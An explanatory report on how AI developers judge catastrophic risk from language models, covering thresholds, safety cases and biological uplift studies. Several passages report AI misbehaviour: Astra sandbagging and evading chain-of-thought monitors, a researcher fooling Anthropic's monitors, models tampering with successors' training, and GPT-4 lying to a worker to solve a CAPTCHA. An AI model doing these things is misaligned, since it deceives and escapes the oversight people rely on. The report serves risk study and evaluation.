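# Judging whether current language models pose catastrophic risks, and how the verdict sets safety priorities

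## What is a catastrophic risk assessment, and who makes one?

A catastrophic risk assessment is a judgement of whether an AI model could contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. The company that built the model usually makes the assessment, and often summarises the result in a word or two. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised its estimate of one such risk, misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. A misaligned model pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users would reject.

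Companies use verdicts like this to help decide which protections to build, how closely to guard the files that make up a model, and whether to delay a release or a training run. That same month, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a very large training run on hold after concluding that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's top tier for hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

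The grades are close enough that companies can confuse them. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for two new Claude models (a system card is the document on tests and safety that a developer publishes at release). The summary had rated alignment risk "low", while the body had rated it "very low". By August, Anthropic's considered rating was "low".

### The basic terms

There is no agreed threshold at which harm becomes catastrophic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the word in its ordinary sense and gives threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths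 or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. An attack that killed two hundred people would therefore meet the legal threshold but not OpenAI's. Both companies address the law in separate documents. OpenAI's (2026), published in May, covers the Californian act and the European Union's code of practice.

A threat model is a specific route from a language model to a catastrophe, including the actor, the steps and the harm. For example, a biology graduate with a grudge uses a chatbot's advice to obtain and grow a known pathogen, then releases it and kills thousands. Many frightening scenarios are never worked out in this detail. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm and some way to measure the ability. The harm must also be new, meaning that the same people could not have caused it at the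 same scale and cost with the tools of 2021 or so, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list for further research.

Developers attach capability thresholds to their threat models. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer judges that it needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. A developer "rules out" a threshold when it concludes from evidence that a model does not reach it. A developer that cannot rule out a threshold has not shown that the model reaches it, and much of the argument in 2026 has been about cases where neither conclusion has been established.

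Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. If ten novices in a hundred finish a laboratory procedure using textbooks and a search engine, and fifteen finish it when they also have the model, the uplift is five percentage points. The size of the uplift depends on which tools the model is compared with. For its lower biological threshold, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with no AI models better than the best of 2023. An assessor who compared a new model with everything on the market in 2026 would find less uplift, because the control group would already have help from last year's models.

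Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a capable model. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to discuss how to culture a pathogen and a second program that reads the conversation and blocks the answer. Safeguards also include limits on who may use a model and protections against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's safeguards by stage: sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model, and protections against misuse once the public can use it.

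The terms that cause the most disagreement are absolute risk and marginal risk. Absolute risk covers everything that could go wrong with a model. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the danger that already exists, including the danger from rival models. If three companies already sell models that can explain how to make a certain toxin, a fourth such model has little marginal risk, though its absolute risk may be as high as each of the others'.

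Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring the absolute risk of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk. If marginal reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by Anthropic's board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the board's members. The weakness of marginal reasoning is that every developer can use it at once, so each company's share of the risk looks small while the total grows.

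### Ability, inclination, access and safeguards

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, what it has access to, and what its safeguards prevent. In practice, a model can look dangerous on one of these factors and not on another, and people who argue about whether a model "is dangerous" are often talking about different factors.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows all four. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has the ability to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, provided it has access to the right tools and connections. Astra did better on inclination than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal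 coding tasks.

The safeguards include monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the running notes it writes before it answers. OpenAI's findings on these monitors were mixed. When testers instructed Astra to evade them, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes escaped detection on certain sabotage tasks. A single score would not capture all the changes in this release: the model's ability had gone up, its inclination to misbehave had gone down by OpenAI's measures, and one of the safeguards had become less dependable.

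The factors that matter most also depend on the threat. When a terrorist misuses a chatbot, the intent to harm comes from the terrorist, so the assessor mostly needs to know what the model can do and how well its refusals and filters hold. When the concern is that the model might cause harm without being directed to, its inclinations and access become central. Theft changes both assessments, because a thief who has the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without filters or monitoring.

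### The four usual threat models

Most assessments of current models deal with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research, and harmful action by the model itself.

Developers distinguish between helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons and helping skilled people make new ones. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. The threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

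OpenAI has two tiers for cyberattack capability. A model reaches the lower tier if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches the higher tier if it can do such things across many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the higher tier.

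Anthropic's core list of risk thresholds does not include one for cyberattacks. Its policy requires every risk report, the company's periodic assessment of catastrophic risk across its models, to cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company may add other subjects, and it tests its models' hacking skill and publishes the results in system cards, but a risk report's overall verdict does not cover every kind of catastrophe. Hacking can still affect the assessment indirectly. Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising its estimate of misalignment risk.

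Automated AI research poses an indirect risk. If models take over developing better models, the other dangers could all arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them, and a lead in AI could upset the balance of power between states. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause.

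Harmful action by the model itself is the hardest of the four risks to picture. Anthropic focuses on models that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive systems, especially inside AI companies. Such a model might tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. This would make a later catastrophe more likely, even if it caused no immediate disaster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 covers this threat under "Sabotage", and the *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers it under "Misalignment in high-stakes settings".

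OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no risk tiers for loss of control. It includes only related research topics, such as a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help, or to undermine the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, does have such tiers.

### Who does the assessing

The practice is only a few years old. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a team from the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, test whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources on their own. GPT-4 could not, though in one exercise it got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The team later became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Anthropic introduced the first company framework, version 1.0 of its policy, on September 19, 2023 (Anthropic,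 2026). OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.

Developers still make most of the important verdicts, because they have the fullest access to a model before release and the power to withhold it. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. At OpenAI, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which top management can accept or reject with oversight from a board committee. At both companies, the people who sign off on the risk are also responsible for the business.

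Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The table compares the three.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons; new weapons | High: helps novices make known agents. Critical: helps experts make new ones, or does the whole job itself | One level, also covering nuclear and radiological weapons |
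| Cyberattack | None | High; Critical | One level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold: staff replaced or progress doubled | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: full automation | One level for acceleration, one for automation |
| Harm by the model itself | One threshold: misaligned models in high-stakes settings | No tier; research topics | Two exploratory levels, for reasoning that could undermine human control |

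The rows match only roughly, and "High" at one company has no exact equivalent at another. Google DeepMind also has a level for harmful manipulation, meaning changing people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The companies keep revising their texts. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been imaginary. Axios noted that much of the framework dated from 2023. When OpenAI released Astra the next month, it described the Critical cyber tier in terms very close to those of the 2025 text.

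Two government bodies test models from several companies. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Department of Commerce. Both have tested models before release by agreement with the developers, and neither began with the power to block a release.

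The independent groups are small and tend to specialise. SecureBio, an American non-profit, works on biological risk and has helped write tests of practical virology. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its overseers or works covertly towards its own goals. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks unaided, and also reviews the companies' arguments. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a project in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the scheme almost immediately, and METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same as the researcher.

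The developer's terms determine how much an outsider can see and publish. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. Transluce and Goodfire build tools for studying the inner workings of models. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the verdict. The Trust can also ask for one.

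METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. They expected different terms for future reviews.

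## How does an assessor argue that a model is not yet dangerous?

The simplest argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe is that it lacks the ability to do so in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Researchers call this an inability argument, and it follows the same steps in every area of risk. The assessor chooses a threat model and identifies a step that the attacker, or the model acting alone, must complete. The assessor then builds a test that is easier than that step and draws out the model's best performance on it. If the model still fails, it should also be unable to complete the real step.

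### The assumption at each step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through this argument for cyberattacks. In its example, someone with a technical background but no security expertise uses a model to attack critical national infrastructure, and becomes as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity. The paper starts with the easiest threat models because a language model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

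This assumes that nobody has overlooked an easier route. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may not know about them, and no list can include a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring the model after release and taking it offline if necessary. A developer cannot take a model offline once anyone can download the weights, and it has strong commercial reasons not to do so even when it can.

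The attacker in the example has to find a flaw in the target's software and then exploit it. An assessor who treats either step as indispensable assumes that the attacker cannot bypass it. Someone who can buy a working exploit from a criminal does not need a model that finds flaws, so the model's failure to find them would be weak evidence that it is not dangerous.

Goemans and colleagues test models with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. This assumes that any model able to do the real attack step would also pass the test. A dangerous model could fail if the puzzles require tricks that real attacks do not. Assessors can set the pass mark by measuring how well novices and apprentices do with only an internet search, but volunteers in a study do not have a real attacker's motives or constraints.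 A company keen to release a model may also be tempted to choose tasks that the model does badly.

The assessor also assumes that real attackers will get no more out of the model than the testers did. This assumption fails if the testers give up too early or the model underperforms on purpose.

Finally, the assessor assumes a model that fails today will stay incapable after release. But users may build better software around it, or train it further if they have the weights. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommended that developers demonstrate a margin of safety, for example by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the task.

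### What sixty failures can show

Even if all these assumptions hold, the testers have to run enough trials. Suppose a model attempts a test task 60 times and fails every time. Its true success rate could be zero, but it could also be about 5%, because a model that succeeds one time in twenty still has roughly a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row. More exactly, the highest success rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, which is 4.9%. When every trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials approximates this limit.

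A 5% success rate per attempt is weak evidence of safety if an attacker can retry. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is more than 50% after 14 attempts and about 99% after 100 (1 − 0.95^100). To show with 95% confidence that 100 attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing any success, testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

The 99% figure depends on the attempts being independent, and often they are not. A model that lacks some piece of knowledge will tend to make the same mistake each time. In the extreme case, a 5% success rate could mean that the model always breaks into one target in twenty and never breaks into the other nineteen. An attacker who tried the same target 100 times would then have only a 5% chance of success, while one who tried 100 different targets would almost certainly get into some of them. For the same reason, testing a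 model 60 times on one puzzle gives much weaker evidence than testing it once on each of 60 puzzles.

Attackers who learn from each failure can also do better than the calculation suggests. How much retrying helps depends on the threat. A hacker can use a program to try again within seconds and can usually tell whether the attempt worked. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may have to wait weeks and buy new materials, without knowing which step went wrong. A developer that monitors its users may also close the attacker's account long before the hundredth attempt.

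The 5% is an upper limit on the success rate for the test, and the real step is supposed to be harder. If it is much harder, the success rate for the real step could be far lower, but the assessor cannot tell how much lower from the 60 failures. Most of the assessor's confidence therefore has to come from the gap in difficulty between the test and the real step.

### Ruled out, not ruled out, or met

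Because the test is easier than the real step, passing it does not prove that a model is dangerous. A developer can therefore reach one of three verdicts: the model does not meet the threshold, the developer cannot rule out that it does, or the model meets it.

OpenAI has reached all three verdicts in cybersecurity. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High tier. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the next version reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for High anyway, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. The same thing happened one tier up with Astra in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber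 capabilities* (2026). By the model's release in September, OpenAI had concluded that it did meet the Critical threshold.

Developers treat "cannot rule out" as "met" because releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards may cause harm they cannot undo. If the model turns out to be harmless, the safeguards will have lost them some money and annoyed some customers, but they can relax the safeguards later. Waiting for better evidence does not solve the problem. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with biological work, but found that more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

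The precaution has drawbacks, including for people who would use the model for good. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, only a group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and wider access for defenders would come later. Defenders therefore had to wait for a tool that could have helped them find flaws in their own systems.

Another drawback is that "we cannot rule it out" persuades few people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it the evidence to convince other developers and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made for a weak case. A rival asked to adopt expensive safeguards can reasonably reply that nobody has shown they are needed.

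### Safety cases

Once a model passes the tests, the developer needs some other reason to think it is safe. Many of the ideas about what that reason could be come from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and several groups of researchers adapted the method to advanced AI in 2024.

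In the version that Clymer and colleagues proposed in March of that year, the developer describes the system and the setting it will run in, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and argues that each is unlikely enough, for example that the chance of catastrophe over a stated period is below 0.1%. The template that Goemans and colleagues published in November breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller and smaller claims, until each is specific enough for a test result to support it. It also lists "defeaters", or ways the claims could be wrong. This lets a critic point to the exact claim that fails.

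The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. After studying the crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both. Independent experts would write the risk case for an AI system, and the regulator would hear both sides, as in a trial.

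### What replaces inability

Clymer and colleagues explain the main kinds of argument by comparing an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber will not steal it if he is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness). The fourth kind of argument relies on a trustworthy AI adviser, much as one might take the word of the head of a security firm. Their list does not include low marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger already present from other sources.

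*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start by arguing that their models were incapable of causing catastrophe, and would later need other arguments, which lacked well-established methods and were untested in the real world. For biology, this shift had begun by February 2026. Anthropic's models were by then passing most of the biological tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk was low.

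An argument from safeguards, or control, is structured much like an argument from inability. Testers play the attacker and try, but fail, to get past the filters and monitors, and the assessor assumes that real attackers would do no better. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies this reasoning to models that might manipulate a company's own staff. It predicts that the reasoning will fail as models approach the ability of human experts, because the testers' best efforts would no longer show the most that the model could do.

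A more basic assumption is that the safeguards are switched on. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these filters did not run on Anthropic's contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026. Tests of how well a filter resists attack would not have revealed this gap.

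In an argument from behaviour, or trustworthiness, the developer claims that the model could do harm but will not. The developer tests the model in many situations, finds that it behaves well, and infers that it will continue to. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why it might not. The world may differ from the tests, for instance because millions of users try harder to corrupt the model than a few testers did. A rare input that never came up in testing may also set off terrible behaviour.

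A model might be hiding its bad behaviour, so arguments that it is safe because it behaves well often depend on the claim that it is unable to hide bad behaviour. Anthropic's August 2026 case on misalignment depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's guide to the case, points out that many of the case's other claims treat a lack of evidence of misbehaviour as evidence that there was none. That is reasonable only if a misbehaving model would probably have left evidence.

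An argument from low marginal risk depends on comparing a developer's models with those of other developers. If Anthropic uses this argument to justify going ahead when it judges industry-wide risk to be high, its policy requires it to compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument harder to use, but the comparison can still be wrong because a developer knows much less about its rivals' models than about its own.

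### From thresholds to overall risk levels

Anthropic's original 2023 policy tied each yes-or-no threshold to a set list of safeguards. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The February 2026 rewrite made an overall judgement of risk the main result.

Anthropic found the thresholds in its policy much more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but no available test could settle whether they had crossed it. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It also found that a fixed list of safeguards for future models was too rigid. The policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic must discuss in each risk report whether its models have crossed them. It must also state how much risk remains with its safeguards in place.

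Anthropic's February 2026 report shows how different the two kinds of answer can be. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give well-resourced groups real help in making new chemical or biological weapons, but found that it had a high level of knowledge relevant to known ones. Anthropic still rated the risk from new weapons higher ("low", with substantial uncertainty) than the risk from known weapons ("very low but not negligible"), because safeguards already covered known weapons and the threat from new ones was harder to assess and potentially much more destructive.

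The drawback of overall risk levels is that they leave more to judgement. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for risks from automated research. A risk may be very low even when the argument for that rating is poor, but readers then have little reason to believe the rating.

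### What "very low" means

Anthropic's summary of its February ratings gives no probability or time period for any of them, so one reader could take "very low" to mean one chance in a hundred and another could take it to mean one in a hundred thousand.

The words do rank risks, which is most useful when a company applies them to the same threat over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version of the company's risk reports, rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. The rating was almost the same in February 2026. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models, and in August the rating rose to "low". These ratings show that the company's concern was growing, but not whether the risk had doubled or increased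 a hundredfold.

Other industries also rate risks in words, but they define how the ratings are used. The International Civil Aviation Organization ranks likelihood and severity on five levels each, with likelihood running from "frequent" to "extremely improbable". The more severe an outcome is, the less likely it must be for the risk to be acceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the usual procedure as two separate stages. The assessor first estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, then compares the estimate with criteria set beforehand. A rating of "very low" can blur these stages because it can be read as both an estimate and permission to go ahead.

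AI companies have mostly not published such criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies, and all fell below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Goemans and colleagues defend using words, arguing that nobody can yet reliably check an AI model against a numerical limit, so a number would suggest more rigour than there is. This is a good reason to avoid a precise figure but a weaker one for not saying even roughly what "very low" covers, since a company could give a wide range and admit that it is a guess.

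A rating can also change because the assessor has become less sure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes the August report's explanation that its claims on misalignment pointed to a "very low" risk, which Anthropic raised to "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz doubted several of the claims but agreed with the rating, and would have chosen "low" even if the claims had convinced him. The rating therefore combines an estimate of the risk with an allowance for error, and Anthropic did not quantify either.

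## How much do current models help people make biological or chemical weapons?

Current models answer practical questions about viruses better than most virologists do, but there is much less evidence that they help people with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial up to that point. Novices with the best models of mid-2025 were no more likely to complete a sequence of virus-making tasks than novices with only the internet, though they tended to get further. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless treated their strongest models as able to help with known weapons, largely because they could not rule it out.

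Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new ones CB-2. The most relevant studies for CB-1 are studies of novices, whereas assessing CB-2 requires knowing what a model adds to the work of experts.

### Knowledge tests

The easiest evidence to collect comes from exam questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety helped to create in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. They cover troubleshooting that virologists learn on the job and seldom write down. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

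Small differences between these scores mean little. When Anthropic updated how it runs the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order even though neither model had changed.

The larger problem is that an expert wrote the questions. Whoever writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed that something went wrong, worked out which details matter and described them in the right terms. A novice may be unable to do any of this. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason high scores overstate how useful a model is to beginners, who also struggle to recognise wrong answers.

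In two of Anthropic's longer tests, a model has to plan the many stages of acquiring a virus. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In another, a model has to design DNA that would get past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on their orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic puts little weight on this result and plans to drop the test, because the automatic marking can pass a design that would not work biologically and fail one that might.

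SecureBio has been trying to avoid this kind of problem. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands what someone could do, which is much harder to test with an exam.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge what they got. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used experts in virology, biosecurity and defence against chemical and biological weapons. Most worked with an earlier version of the model that had no safety training, since refusals would have hidden what it could do. The experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant insights that few experts anywhere could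 provide.

The median rating from the biologists was 2. Two of the three chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given a 4 to any model that Anthropic tested. With a panel this small, replacing one chemist could change the result a lot.

Red-teaming can reveal faults that an exam would miss, because an expert can follow an idea through and see where it fails. But red-teaming has no control group, so an expert who says the model saved a week is guessing how long the work would have taken without it.

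Experts may also get more help from a model than beginners would. The experts found that Mythos 5.1 presented optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then readily revised its answers. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others built on them. Anthropic's science fellows, who are not weapons specialists, tried a similar exercise and produced plans that were only marginally feasible.

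### Planning studies and the decisions of 2025

A planning study adds the missing control group, which plans an attack using the internet alone while other participants use both a model and the internet. Experts then score the plans.

RAND, an American research institute, published an early study of this kind in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had about a dozen small teams, only some of which had a language model, play non-state groups planning a large biological attack. Team members could spend up to 80 hours each over seven weeks. Expert judges scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between teams with a model and teams without one.

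OpenAI published a larger study the same month. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. They gave half of each group access to GPT-4 and asked all the participants questions about each stage of creating a biological threat. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

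Those results concern models that are now several generations old. The method also has a weakness that would remain with newer models, because a plan may look complete on paper and still fail if its author cannot keep cells alive. Language models are good at producing text that looks complete, so judges may give them too much credit.

By May 2025, Anthropic was getting different results in its own trial, which gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic also ran red-teaming exercises and tests of virology and DNA design, described in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. It concluded that it could not rule out enough uplift to require its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stronger protections against misuse and theft, so it released the model with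 them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company had shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model's help. Finding out would require watching novices do laboratory work.

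### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran such a trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025, using harmless materials. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups.

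The five tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measure a quantity of RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

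The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table also gives the results for each task. A risk ratio above 1 means the group with models did better, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Difference in success rate, in percentage points | Risk ratio | *P* |
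|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

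None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for cell culture comes close, with 68.8% of the people with models succeeding against 55.3% of those without. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

The group with models also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks, all but measuring liquids, into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models than of the group without them completed every step except the last one in DNA assembly. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

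Participants in both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with access to models came to think the models helped them less, while those without access came to think models would have helped them more. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got the details of DNA assembly wrong. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

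### Why the result does not show zero uplift

Only nine of the trial's 153 participants succeeded, too few to measure uplift precisely. The confidence interval for the main outcome includes models cutting the success rate by three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, and anything in between. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

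The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a language model makes people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single estimate from the trial, and it is evidence against the view that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners the skills of a virologist. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

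Whether a 1.4-fold uplift is small depends on how many people try, which the trial cannot measure. If five in every hundred would succeed at some dangerous step without a model, about seven would succeed with one. That difference hardly matters if two people in the world are trying, but it matters more if thousands are.

It is also hard to infer from this result how much models would help in a real attempt. The researchers made success easier by supplying a working laboratory and the materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and not asking participants to combine the steps into a single project. On the other hand, participants could not ask another person for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks. These conditions applied to both groups, so it isn't clear whether they raised or lowered the measured uplift.

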